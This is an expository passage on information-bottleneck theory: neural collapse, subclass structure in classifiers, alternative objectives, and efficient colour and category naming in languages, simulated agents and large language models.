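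On the digits, a network with λ = 0.001 misclassified 1.13 per cent of the 10,000 test images, against 1.38 per cent for the same kind of network without the penalty. Above a λ of about 0.01 the error rose sharply, because the code carried less than log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which is too little to distinguish ten digits. The best results came at values of λ where the upper bound on the rate was roughly 10 to 100 bits. The true rate may have been lower, but these results give no evidence that the best classifiers were near the 3.3-bit minimum.

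Alemi and colleagues also trained networks with a two-dimensional code, in which each image appears as a small cloud. A stronger compression penalty enlarged the clouds relative to the distances between them. Differences within a class became unreadable first. At intermediate settings, the network still predicted the digit well, but it was hard to tell which image of that digit had produced a given code. With more compression, the clouds of different digits overlapped, until almost all the class information was lost.

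*Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) describes Ian Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck, a variant that explicitly penalises within-class information. Its revised form minimises I(X;Z|Y) − γI(Y;Z), where γ is the weight on label information. For a network that labels animals as birds or fish, the first term includes everything the code holds about species within each class.

A rate penalty need not harm fine distinctions when the labels depend on them. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict named attributes from a picture and then predict its class from those attributes. They penalised the information the attribute layer keeps about the picture. On CUB, a set of bird photographs labelled by species, one network's accuracy rose from 70.8 to 72.7 per cent. Results were mixed on AwA2, a set of animal photographs,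 where one version of the penalty reduced a network's accuracy from 83.6 to 82.3 per cent. In these networks, compression can remove a photograph's background, but merging two species would produce wrong answers.

### Neural collapse

Ordinary classifiers have no such penalty, yet their last hidden layer can look like the minimal code. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that continue training after they classify every training image correctly. They named the resulting pattern neural collapse and described four parts of it:

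1. The representations of each class converge on their average.
2. The class averages become equally long, measured from the overall average, and as far apart as possible.
3. The weights of the final layer line up with the class averages.
4. The network in effect chooses the class with the nearest average.

The usual measure of the first part is

NC₁ = (1/C) · Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of representations around their own class average, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which stands in for division. Complete collapse gives zero.

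A layer with a small NC₁ can still distinguish species, because NC₁ depends on the size of the remaining variation within classes and not on whether it follows species. Suppose a one-dimensional layer puts robins at 1.01, sparrows at 0.99, trout at −0.99 and salmon at −1.01. The variance within classes is 0.01² and the variance between them is 1, so NC₁ is 0.00005. By this measure the layer has almost completely collapsed, but a threshold at 1 still separates every robin from every sparrow.

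The second part of the pattern is a different problem for the compression account. In the ideal arrangement, known as a simplex equiangular tight frame, all class averages are equally far apart, and with C classes the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1). Two averages point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and with ten, every cosine is about −0.11. A fully collapsed network trained on the labels robin, sparrow and sofa puts robin as far from sparrow as from sofa. Its last layer has perfect clusters but no trace of the broader category "bird". Very tight clusters are therefore poor evidence of semantic structure, which also depends on the distances between clusters.

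Theorists have explained the pattern with a simplified model that lets training place each representation anywhere. The convexity argument then applies again, so moving all the members of a class to their average cannot raise the prediction loss, and it lowers any penalty on the length of the vectors. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) point out in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that this model leaves out the images. Its prediction depends only on the labels, so the members of a collapsed class need not share any meaning. An experiment by Zhu and colleagues with random labels gave the prediction some support.

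Researchers also disagree about how far collapse extends beyond the training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found several settings in which stronger collapse on training images went with worse performance on test images and new tasks. According to Yang and colleagues, Hui and his co-authors concluded that collapse occurs only on the training set, while Galanti and colleagues reported that it extends to test images and new classes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), by contrast, says that the structure is often beneficial and can improve generalisation.

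### Ten classes from five labels

Yang and colleagues tested directly whether a collapsed layer still contains subclasses. They merged the ten labels of the CIFAR-10 photographs in pairs, so that airplanes shared a label with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained standard networks on the five merged labels until the networks classified every training image correctly.

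By the usual measures, the last layer of a ResNet-18, a common network design, collapsed into five clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. These subclusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs. Earlier in training, the layer had formed ten clusters, which later drew together into five, so the network separated the pictures by appearance before it grouped them by label. This resembles the claim that networks learn detail first and then merge inputs with the same output, except that here the merging stayed incomplete.

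To measure how much remained, Yang and colleagues used a clustering program to split each of the five groups in two without using the original labels. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen representations to predict the ten clusters, then matched the clusters to the original classes using the pairing that gave the highest accuracy. The classifier identified more than 93 per cent of test images correctly, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The only outside information was the number of original classes and the matching of clusters to class names.

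The accuracy gives a lower limit on the subclass information in the layer. Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes 3.32 bits. Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty left by a classifier with a known error rate. At 93 per cent accuracy, at most 0.59 bits of uncertainty remain, so the layer holds at least 2.73 bits about the original class. The five training labels can account for 2.32 of these. The representation must therefore hold at least 0.41 bits of the 1 bit that separates the members of each pair, whereas a minimal code would hold none.

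Birds and horses look nothing alike, so they are easier to separate than robins and sparrows. Yang and colleagues tested more similar classes in a second experiment, using CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 natural groups of five, such as aquatic mammals. When they trained on the 20 group labels, two-dimensional plots of the last layer showed bicycles mixed with motorcycles but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped. When they instead assigned the 100 classes to 20 groups at random, the members of each group were much better separated. Training thus best preserved the differences between classes that people would be unlikely to group together.

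The layer may still contain a consistent difference between bicycles and motorcycles even if they overlap in the plots, because the plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two. A linear probe trained with the original labels would be a stronger test, like the probes researchers later used for emotion labels in language models.

Yang and colleagues also split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two, giving 20 labels with no visible difference between the two halves of a class. The network first formed ten clusters. At the end of training, the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes, though less clearly than before. Complete collapse would have put all 20 labels at equal distances from one another, but the similarity of the images kept the halves of each class closer together.

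These results depend on the network and its settings. Yang and colleagues saw subclusters in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG networks, and some learning rates and strengths of weight decay produced clearer subclusters than others. They also proved a related result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on artificial data in which four well-separated clusters share two labels. After a certain number of training steps, representations are much more similar within a cluster than between two clusters with the same label. The proof doesn't guarantee that this difference lasts, so much longer training could still reduce it.

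### Better separation and worse transfer

Some training losses favor merging subclasses more strongly. Supervised contrastive loss falls when pictures with the same label have similar representations and pictures with different labels have dissimilar ones. In 2021 Florian Graf and colleagues proved that, with balanced classes and enough dimensions, this loss is lowest when each class shrinks to a single point (called class collapse) and the points form the same equal-distance arrangement as in neural collapse.

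An example with four pictures shows why. Their representations are directions in a plane, with robin and sparrow pointing the same way and trout and salmon pointing the opposite way. The loss for the robin is the negative logarithm of e^(similarity to the sparrow) divided by the sum of e^(similarity) over the other three pictures, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two representations. This equals log(1 + 2e⁻²), or 0.24 nats. If the robin and sparrow turn 30 degrees in opposite directions, and the two fish do the same, the robin's similarity to the sparrow falls to 0.5, its similarities to the fish become −1 and −0.5, and the loss rises to 0.46 nats. The bird and fish labels are as easy to read as before, but separating the species within each class has nearly doubled the loss.

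Losing the differences within a class matters when someone reuses the network for a finer task. In 2022 Mayee Chen and colleagues studied transfer from coarse to fine labels, where a network trains on labels like "bird" and a simple classifier then has to identify species from its representations. They reported that class collapse hurts such transfer and that adding a term to spread out the members of each class helps. They also argued that spread is not enough, because swapping the representations of half the robins with those of half the sparrows would leave the class just as spread out but mix the two species. Training also has to place similar pictures together, so they added a decoder that reconstructs the input.

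The same conflict appears with less extreme losses. In 2021 Simon Kornblith and colleagues compared many training objectives on ImageNet. Several gave better accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy and separated the ImageNet classes more sharply, but their frozen features transferred substantially worse to other datasets. The networks differed mainly in their last few layers, and the choice of objective made little difference when all the weights were fine-tuned on the new task. Earlier layers had evidently kept much of what the new tasks needed, so a poor probe result at the last layer is weak evidence about the whole network.

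### Rewarding variety within a class

In 2020 Yaodong Yu and colleagues proposed maximal coding rate reduction, an objective that separates classes but also rewards differences inside them. Put the representations of m pictures, each with d numbers, in the columns of a matrix Z. The bits per picture needed to encode them with an error of about ε are approximately

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(mε²)) ZZᵀ),

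where det is the determinant and I the identity matrix. R is larger when the representations spread over more directions. Training maximises

ΔR = R(Z) − Σⱼ (mⱼ/m) R(Zⱼ),

where Zⱼ contains the mⱼ pictures in class j. The objective is the number of bits saved by encoding each class separately instead of all the pictures together. The representations have a fixed length, so the network cannot raise the score simply by making them longer.

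Spreading out a class raises the amount subtracted, but it also raises R(Z), often by more, so the score does not always favour collapse. Suppose robin, sparrow, trout and salmon are equally common and d = 4. A network can give each label one direction, or give each species its own direction at right angles to the rest. The scores in bits are as follows.

| Allowed error ε | Species merged | Species separate |
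|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| 0.2 | 2.34 | 3.73 |

At ε = 0.5, encoding the classes one by one takes 1.13 more bits when the species are separated, and encoding everything together takes 1.47 more, so the score rises. When the allowed error is large, merging the species scores slightly higher. Yu and colleagues proved more generally that, for a sufficiently small ε and enough dimensions, the best solution gives each class a set of directions at right angles to those of every other class and spreads the class evenly over as many of them as it can.

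The choice of ε determines whether the objective favours fine distinctions, much as β does in the information bottleneck. But even with a small ε, ΔR does not depend on which picture gets which representation within a class. The swap of robins and sparrows that Chen and colleagues described would leave it unchanged. The variation within a class corresponds to species only if the network tends to give similar pictures similar representations.

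### One encoder for every rate

Another approach leaves the distinctions in the encoder and decides later how many of them to send. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, start from the Gaussian case. The directions that the best code can add as β rises never change. Only their strengths relative to the noise do, and a direction with correlation ρ to the outcome has the squared strength

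α² = (βρ² − 1)/(1 − ρ²) for β above 1/ρ², and 0 below that.

A direction with strength α uses ½ log₂(1 + α²) bits. Suppose a broad distinction has ρ² = 0.8 and a fine one has ρ² = 0.1. At β = 5, the encoder uses 2 bits for the broad distinction and none for the fine one. At β = 20, it uses 3.1 and 0.5 bits. An encoder that computes both directions can be used at either value of β, and the fine distinction is absent at β = 5 only because its strength is zero.

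For other kinds of data, Tavakoli and Bose use the sufficiency deficit of a fixed encoder F, I(X;Y|F(X)), to measure the information about Y that is in the input X but not in the encoder's output. If the deficit is zero, a suitable compressor placed after the encoder can reach the best trade-off at every β.

They tested the idea on four image collections, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They trained an encoder without a rate penalty, froze it, and fitted a small compressor and decoder at each of eight penalties. For comparison, they trained a complete variational bottleneck network at each penalty. Average accuracy was 65.6 per cent with the frozen encoder and 57.3 per cent with the complete networks. Most of the gap came from strong compression. At λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the complete networks collapsed to a rate of zero and their accuracy fell to chance, about 10 per cent, while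 the system with the frozen encoder reached 29 per cent.

Above about 3 nats (4.3 bits), the complete networks had a lower prediction loss than separation did at the same measured rate, so they compressed better when they did not collapse. Separation mainly improved stability and reduced computation, with 7.7 times fewer training operations by Tavakoli and Bose's estimate.

Freezing the encoder does not by itself preserve information about subclasses. In these experiments, the compressor received only ten class probabilities for each picture. A deficit of zero means that no information about the chosen label is missing. Suppose an encoder outputs only "bird" or "fish", and the new task is to identify one of four equally common species, two birds and two fish. The encoder's deficit is then 1 bit, and no compressor added afterwards can restore the missing information. The encoder's output must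 already distinguish the species, which requires either richer labels or an objective that preserves variety within classes.

### Rare distinctions with a high cost

Even a label that includes the important distinction may not protect it. Mutual information depends on how often outcomes occur and not on what a mistake costs. If 1 per cent of mushrooms are toxic, complete knowledge of toxicity is worth

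−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 = 0.08 bits.

Suppose that the mushrooms also come in two equally common kinds, one best fried and one best stewed, and that 1 per cent of each kind is toxic. Knowing the kind provides 1 bit of information, over twelve times as much as knowing whether a mushroom is toxic. A system with only two codes therefore keeps the most information by using one code for each kind, so each code covers both toxic and safe mushrooms.

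Now suppose the loss is 1,000 for eating a toxic mushroom, 1 for throwing away a safe one, and 0.1 for cooking a safe one the wrong way. The table shows the average loss with the best decision in each case.

| What the code records | Bits about the mushroom | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.99 |
| Kind | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity | 0.08 | 0.05 |

A cook who knows only each mushroom's kind should throw them all away, because eating them would bring an average loss of 10. If the cook instead knows only which mushrooms are toxic, he can eat the safe ones but will sometimes use the wrong recipe.

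With unlimited codes and perfectly reliable signs, the information bottleneck would keep both distinctions at any β above 1. But if a warning mark appears on 90 per cent of toxic mushrooms and 10 per cent of safe ones, Wu and Fischer's formula gives a critical β of about 15 for the mark, while the kind still separates at 1. The method would therefore discard the mark at any β between 1 and about 15, regardless of how deadly the toxic mushrooms are.

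Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method*, keep I(X;Z) as the rate but replace I(Z;Y) with the amount by which the code improves a decision. If ℓ(y,a) is the loss from taking action a when the outcome is y, the usefulness of Z is

(lowest average loss without Z) − (lowest average loss with Z).

Statisticians call this the expected value of sample information. In the mushroom example, this value is 0.94 for toxicity and zero for the kind alone. When the action is to state probabilities for the outcomes and the loss is logarithmic, it becomes I(Z;Y), so the original method is a special case.

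Kamatsuka and Yoshida derive update rules like those of Tishby and colleagues, but replace the KL divergence with the expected loss of each code. Their numerical example has three inputs, three outcomes and two codes. Switching from logarithmic loss to squared error, with the rate held at about 0.36 bits, raised the third input's probability of being assigned the second input's main code from 78 to 94 per cent. The choice of loss can therefore change how inputs are grouped even at the same level of compression, although an example this small cannot show how the method would perform in a large network.

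The change also means that someone must decide how bad each mistake is, a choice that the information bottleneck had removed. That is easy for mushrooms, but a general-purpose network may be used for tasks where nobody knew during training how bad each mistake would be.

### Telling similar pictures apart in memory

Discarding detail may sometimes make a fine distinction easier to use. In *A compressed code for memory discrimination*, Zhou, Noh and colleagues (2025) studied a memory test in which people see pictures of everyday objects and later have to distinguish them from similar pictures, called lures. They proposed that people succeed because the brain discards overlapping information, whereas a common explanation is that it expands its codes to make similar pictures more distinct.

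Suppose that two pictures have ten features, each with a value of 1 or −1, and differ only in the tenth. The cosine similarity of their full codes is 0.8. If a code drops the nine shared features, the similarity falls to −1. This compression adds no information, but it makes noise less likely to hide the difference when memory compares whole patterns. If the code drops the tenth feature instead, the two pictures' codes become identical.

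Zhou and colleagues used neural networks to represent 1,152 pairs of pictures and calculated how much information would be lost by compressing one picture in each pair into the other. Pairs with greater loss were easier to tell apart. The rank correlations were 0.25 to 0.40 for networks that represented mainly visual features and 0.09 to 0.19 for those that represented mainly meaning. Networks trained to reconstruct single pictures showed no reliable relationship. Across people, greater loss predicted better performance in 21 of 24 tests. Brain scans also linked performance to reduced dimensionality and information loss in visual areas and parts of the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

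The correlations support compression less strongly than they may seem to. Zhou and colleagues derived the loss from the distance between the two pictures' representations, so pairs with a high loss also look more different. Almost any theory of memory predicts that such pairs are easier. A stronger test would vary the compression while keeping the pictures the same.

However, people did worse on pictures for which the compression model discarded more bits per unit of distortion, both immediately and after a week. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to too much compression, which leaves only the gist in memory and can lead people to accept a lure as the picture they saw.

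## Vocabularies close to the theoretical bound (2018 to 2026)

Image classifiers are hard to compare with the best possible code, but vocabularies are easier. A single word covers things that people can tell apart. In a small domain such as colour, researchers can record which things share a word and compare the result with the best vocabulary the theory allows. This work is the strongest evidence that human categories reflect a pressure to compress.

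### A colour word as a compressed code

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* that languages compress ideas into words by optimising the information bottleneck trade-off. In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and a listener hears only a word for it.

In a shorter account, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) represent the speaker's meaning as a probability distribution over colours. The distribution is a Gaussian centred on the intended colour in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance approximates how different two colours look. Its width represents perceptual uncertainty, and they set it to a distance at which people can comfortably distinguish two colours. The speaker chooses word w for meaning m with probability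 q(w|m). The listener interprets the word as the average of the meanings it could express, weighted by how likely each one is given the word.

Here the meaning M is the input, the word W is the code, and the colour U is the relevance variable. Complexity is the rate, I(M;W). Accuracy is I(W;U), the information the word gives about the colour. As in the general method, the accuracy lost is the average KL divergence, here between the speaker's meaning and the listener's interpretation.

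A ring of four hues (red, yellow, green and blue) shows how to score a vocabulary with these measures. Suppose people need to mention each hue equally often. A speaker who means red gives red a probability of 0.5, its neighbours yellow and blue 0.25 each, and green 0. The other meanings follow the same pattern.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
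| "Red or yellow" and "green or blue" | 1 | 0.19 |
| "Red or green" and "yellow or blue" | 1 | 0 |
| A word for each hue | 2 | 0.50 |

The two-word vocabularies are equally complex, but a listener who hears "red or green" learns nothing because those two meanings average to an even spread over the ring. An efficient vocabulary therefore uses the same word for neighbouring colours, even though the objective has no rule about neighbours.

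### How close 110 languages come

The data came from the World Color Survey, which recorded colour names in 110 unwritten languages of non-industrialised societies. According to *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns in color naming*, an average of 24 speakers per language named 330 colour chips, shown one at a time. Zaslavsky and colleagues added American English. For each language, they set q(w|m) to the share of speakers who used each word for each chip, so a chip that speakers called by two different words belongs partly to two categories.

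Calculating the bound also requires the need distribution, p(m), which is how often people need to communicate each meaning. They estimated it from each language's naming data, using a statistical rule called the least informative prior, and averaged the estimates across languages. They then solved the IB problem for many values of β. The best vocabulary has a single word when β is 1 or less, and a separate word for every chip as β approaches infinity.

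They scored each language by its inefficiency,

ε = (F[q] − F*) / β,

where F[q] is the IB objective for the language, F* is the lowest value possible, and β takes whatever value makes ε smallest. When the language and the optimal system have the same complexity, ε is the accuracy that the language gives up. To avoid judging a language by a need distribution fitted to it, they estimated the distribution from four fifths of the languages and scored the rest, in five rounds. The average inefficiency was 0.18 bits. The languages also resembled the optimal systems, with an average dissimilarity of 0.18 on a scale where 0 means identical.

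For comparison, they tested an earlier theory that measured complexity by the logarithm of the number of frequent colour words. Under that theory, average inefficiency rose to 0.70 and dissimilarity to 0.47. When complexity depends only on the number of words, a word that covers a few chips adds as much as one that covers half the chart. With mutual information, the smaller category adds less complexity, and less still if speakers disagree about where it ends.

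All these vocabularies lie on a short stretch of the bound. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, report complexities of 0.84 to 2.65 bits for the survey languages, whereas identifying one of 330 equally common chips would take 8.4 bits. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, put the corresponding values of β between 1 and 1.14. Since the slope of the bound is 1/β, a small increase in complexity would add at least 0.88 bits of accuracy per bit of complexity. People therefore leave unnamed many distinctions that would add almost as much accuracy as complexity. The theory describes the best vocabulary at each β but does not explain why languages have such low values.

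### The order of new colour words

As β rises, the optimal colour categories split at critical values, as the noun clusters did in the 1993 work. In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that languages acquire colour words in a partly fixed order. In their order, words for dark and light come first, then red, then green and yellow in either order, then blue, with words such as brown and pink later. Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues reported in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) that the sequence in which colour categories emerge along the bound roughly matches this order.

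It also includes gradual changes that a list of stages leaves out. A new category can start with weak, uncertain membership and become more distinct as β rises, much as robin and sparrow separated only partly just above their critical value. Changing β alone thus alters both the number of categories and how sharply they divide the colours.

Languages with three colour words are an exception, since Carlsson and colleagues note that the optimal three-word system differs qualitatively from those in the survey. The survey also compares different languages rather than following one over time, so it is more direct evidence that the sequence orders colour vocabularies by complexity than that languages developed in that order.

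### Containers and animals

In 2019 Zaslavsky and colleagues extended the model to household containers and animals, which have no standard perceptual space like CIELAB. For containers, they used names that Dutch and French speakers had given to 192 pictures of bottles, boxes and similar objects. They estimated the meanings from a separate task in which 65 Dutch speakers sorted the pictures into piles. They represented each container's meaning as a probability distribution over the containers, with more probability on those that people grouped with it more often.

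The best-fitting β was about 1.2, again close to 1. The control was a set of 10,000 hypothetical vocabularies for each language, made by shuffling which container received which pattern of names.

| Vocabulary | Inefficiency | Dissimilarity to the optimal system |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch speakers | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled Dutch | 0.29 on average | 0.59 on average |
| French speakers | 0.18 | 0.11 |
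| Shuffled French | 0.31 on average | 0.56 on average |

Both languages did better than every shuffled version, but this is a fairly easy test, because shuffling gives the same name to containers that have little in common. The low dissimilarity is more informative, because it means the optimal systems also reproduced speakers' disagreement about many containers. For a container midway between two categories, either name conveys about the same information, so a rule that forced everyone to agree would add complexity for little gain. The match was imperfect, however. Both optimal systems separated the containers that French speakers call *bouteille* from those they call *flacon*, but Dutch does not divide them in the same way.

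Zaslavsky and colleagues also compared the bound with the order in which languages gain words for animals, as Cecil Brown proposed it in 1984 from data on 144 languages. In Brown's sequence, words for fish, bird and snake come before words for mammal and "wug", a category of worms and small insects. Zaslavsky and colleagues described 113 kinds of animal by 757 features that Dutch speakers had listed, such as "is big" and "is edible", and assumed that people mention familiar animals more often.

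Fish were the first category to separate from the rest. The three-category system added wugs, and the four-category system separated birds from mammals. Wugs therefore appeared too early, and snakes never got their own category. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggested that features listed by Dutch speakers might reflect a Western view of animals. They could compare only broad categories, not the finer names that people also know. The four-category system, for example, gives robins and sparrows the same word, "bird", which is at the level that Rosch and her colleagues found to be basic.

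### How much depends on the assumptions

Whether a vocabulary counts as efficient depends on the assumed meanings. If the speaker on the ring of four hues cannot tell red from green or yellow from blue, a meaning of red gives red and green a probability of 0.5 each. The accuracy of the vocabulary with "red or green" and "yellow or blue" then rises from zero to 1 bit, while the accuracy of the vocabulary that separates red and yellow from green and blue falls to zero.

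The need distribution also affects which grouping is best. With the original meanings, when people mentioned all four hues equally often, grouping red with yellow and green with blue was as good as grouping red with blue and yellow with green. If people instead mention red and yellow 45 per cent of the time each, and green and blue 5 per cent each, the first grouping gives 0.07 bits of accuracy for 0.47 bits of complexity. The second gives 0.24 bits of accuracy for 1 bit of complexity, which is more accuracy per bit.

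For colour, the assumptions have some independent support. CIELAB is a model of vision and was not fitted to the survey's colour names. Chaabouni and colleagues assumed that people need all 330 colours equally often and still found human languages near the bound. The container results also held when needs were assumed to be equal, though the fit was poorer. The meanings assumed for containers are less well supported, because people may sort objects partly by what they call them. Zaslavsky and colleagues acknowledged that this representation needs further validation.

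Carlsson and colleagues raised a different concern, that many efficient vocabularies are unlike any human one. They generated artificial systems by choosing a random central colour for each word and making the word less likely for colours further from it. They made 100 systems for each vocabulary size from three to ten words, all within the human range of complexity. These systems tended to be more efficient than the human languages, but 38 per cent did not closely resemble any language in the survey.

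A vocabulary of compact regions can therefore come close to the bound wherever its boundaries fall, but not every such vocabulary does. Carlsson and colleagues also divided the colour chart into vertical stripes by hue, ignoring lightness. Each stripe was compact, with no gaps or indentations, and a neural network learned the categories easily, but they were not especially efficient. Efficiency rules out many vocabularies but does not single out the ones people use, so something else must have guided languages towards those.

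### Agents that invent colour words

Simulations can test what that might be. In *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022), Tucker, Shah and colleagues gave artificial agents an explicit penalty on complexity. A speaker network saw a colour and sent a signal to a listener network, which had to choose between that colour and another. The speaker's output went through a noisy step and then snapped to the nearest entry in a list of vectors, which served as its words. Training maximised

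λ₁ · (success in the game) − λ₂ · (error in reconstructing the colour) − λ₃ · (complexity).

As Tucker and colleagues gradually raised λ₃ during training, the agents used fewer and fewer words, for instance merging yellow with orange. In five runs, they stayed close to the bound throughout. To find a good match for each of the 110 survey languages, Tucker and colleagues needed agents trained under different penalties. The distance between two words' vectors also closely predicted the distance between their colours (r² = 0.97). These results show that gradient descent can find efficient vocabularies when the objective includes a penalty that favours them, but not that networks compress without one.

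Chaabouni and colleagues had already obtained similar results without a complexity penalty. Their agents could use 1,024 words, more than enough to give each of the 330 colours its own, and training rewarded only correct choices in the game. In 60 successful runs, the agents developed vocabularies near the bound, with a complexity between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, almost the same range as human languages.

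The agents stopped short of perfect play. At each level of difficulty, the best agents chose correctly 95 to 99 per cent of the time, using at most 2.7 bits. Vocabularies that Chaabouni and colleagues built with a clustering program could reach 100 per cent, but needed 3.1 to 5.4 bits. When the researchers let the agents exchange increasingly continuous signals, complexity rose and the systems eventually became inefficient. They concluded that using separate words acts as a bottleneck. A limit on complexity can therefore come from the means of communication, even when the training objective has no term for complexity.

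Carlsson and colleagues added learning across generations. In each generation, a new speaker first learned from 300 colour–name pairs produced by the previous speaker. The speaker and a listener then played a colour game and adjusted their networks to improve their joint score, which was higher when the listener's guess looked more like the intended colour. After the game, the speaker named colours for the next generation to learn from. This continued until the vocabulary was stable, for at most 250 generations.

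With both learning and communication, the vocabularies were efficient (median inefficiency 0.07) and stayed within the human range of complexity. They were also closer to human languages than random efficient systems. When Carlsson and colleagues started with random systems that were efficient but unlike human ones, the average dissimilarity to the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25.

Learning without communication also produced fairly efficient vocabularies, but they tended to be too simple, and about 6 per cent of them shrank to a single word. With communication but no inheritance, many vocabularies became more complex than any in the survey. Combining the two therefore mainly affected how many distinctions the vocabularies kept. It also helped account for the three-word exception, since most of the three-word vocabularies resembled those of real languages and a smaller group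 resembled the IB optimum. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that cultural evolution may reach the human-like vocabularies more easily, even though they are slightly less efficient.

### English colour names from language models

The agents in these experiments learned colour words from scratch, whereas large language models have already been trained on a huge amount of human text about colour. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) first measured how well 39 models from the Gemini, Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Olmo and GPT-2 families reproduce English colour naming. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the others from 2024 and early 2025, so the results do not cover the leading models of 2026.

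The prompt for each of the 330 chips contained the chip's red, green and blue values and an instruction to name the chip with one of 14 English colour words. Because this list was fixed in advance, a model had to assign words to chips but not choose the vocabulary.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, came close to the English system. Many others used less complex systems than English speakers do, and some produced no coherent categories. Larger models generally did better, as did instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following requests. But Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and instruction tuning, aligned poorly with English. A few models had category boundaries more like those of languages in the World Color Survey than those of English.

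The form of the input also mattered. Smaller models that accept images tended to improve when given a patch of colour instead of numbers, but larger ones did not. When Imel and Zaslavsky gave the four best models CIELAB coordinates instead of red, green and blue values, the models' naming became much noisier. CIELAB represents human colour similarity better, so it should have helped if the models were simply grouping nearby points. They probably relied instead on associations between colour words and red, green and blue values, which are common in online text.

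Olmo 2 32B has public checkpoints, so Imel and Zaslavsky could follow its colour naming during training. Agreement with English rose only slightly during the first stage, which used up to 6 trillion tokens. It jumped within the first 1,000 steps of the second stage, which used selected data that included instructions. Naming tests alone cannot show whether the model formed better colour categories at that point or became better at answering questions about colours it already represented.

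### Thirteen generations of invented words

A model can match English by repeating what it learned from English text. To look for a more general bias towards efficient categories, Imel and Zaslavsky repeated with language models an experiment that Jing Xu and colleagues ran with people in 2013. In the original, each participant learned invented names for a sample of colours and then named all 330 colours. The next participant learned from a sample of those answers, and so on for 13 generations. The first names were random, but later generations developed vocabularies that resembled those of real languages. A later analysis found that these vocabularies also lay near the IB bound.

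Such chains can reveal what learners tend to expect, because each learner sees only part of the vocabulary and has to guess the rest. If all the learners are ideal Bayesian reasoners with the same prior expectations, the distribution of vocabularies eventually converges to those expectations. People and language models may not meet these conditions, and 13 generations may be too few for convergence.

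In the language-model version, the prompt gave six examples for each allowed word, pairing colours, written as numerical "features", with invented labels such as "Tovo" and "Zarn". It didn't say that the numbers stood for colours. The model then labelled all 330 chips one by one, and a random sample of its answers became the examples in the next generation's prompt. The model's weights never changed, so only the examples passed the vocabulary from one generation to the next. Imel and Zaslavsky tested vocabularies of two to six words and of 14 words on four instruction-tuned models, Gemini 2.0 Flash (made generally available in February 2025), Gemma 3 27B (March 2025), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) and Qwen 2.5 32B (September 2024).

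All four models moved from random labels towards efficient systems and came near the bound after about four generations. Gemini's final vocabularies covered about the same range of complexity as human languages and the human chains, while the other three models' vocabularies stayed at the simple end. The 14-word condition, with 84 examples in each prompt, was especially hard for them, and most soon fell to low complexity. Even Gemini only occasionally passed the check on whether it could recall those examples correctly.

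Imel and Zaslavsky also tried smaller models with vocabularies of up to six words. Of 20 chains, 19 ended with a single word for all colours and the other ended with two words. This resembles the effect of learning without communication in Carlsson and colleagues' simulations. A chain has no listener who needs to tell colours apart, so distinctions that a model fails to pass on can disappear without penalty.

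Two controls separate Gemini from the other models. One shifted each final vocabulary along the hue dimension of the colour chart, which moved the category boundaries but kept the categories' shapes. This made Gemini's vocabularies significantly less efficient and less like human languages. The results for the other models were inconclusive, so their vocabularies may be close to the bound more because they have a few broad, compact categories than because of where the boundaries lie.

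The second control replaced the language model with a simple program that gave each colour the label of the nearest example. In the 14-word condition, Gemini's vocabularies were more efficient than the program's and more similar to human and optimal systems. The vocabularies of the open-weight models (Gemma, Llama and Qwen) were significantly less similar to human and optimal systems than the program's were. Extending labels to nearby colours is therefore not enough to explain Gemini's results.

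Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that Gemini has a learning bias towards efficient compression that goes beyond imitating its training text. The invented labels rule out the simplest kind of imitation, repeating English colour names. But Gemini received the colours as numbers in a standard computer format, and it may have recognised them and drawn on what it knew about colour categories in many languages.

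Another of their experiments makes this explanation plausible. They gave Gemini circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them, with four invented labels. Gemini had difficulty when the circles were presented as pairs of numbers, which Imel and Zaslavsky attributed to a lack of online text connecting such numbers with anything visible. When it saw images instead, the labels settled into compact regions over the generations. This is some evidence of a bias outside colour, but they did not measure whether the categories were efficient in the IB sense.

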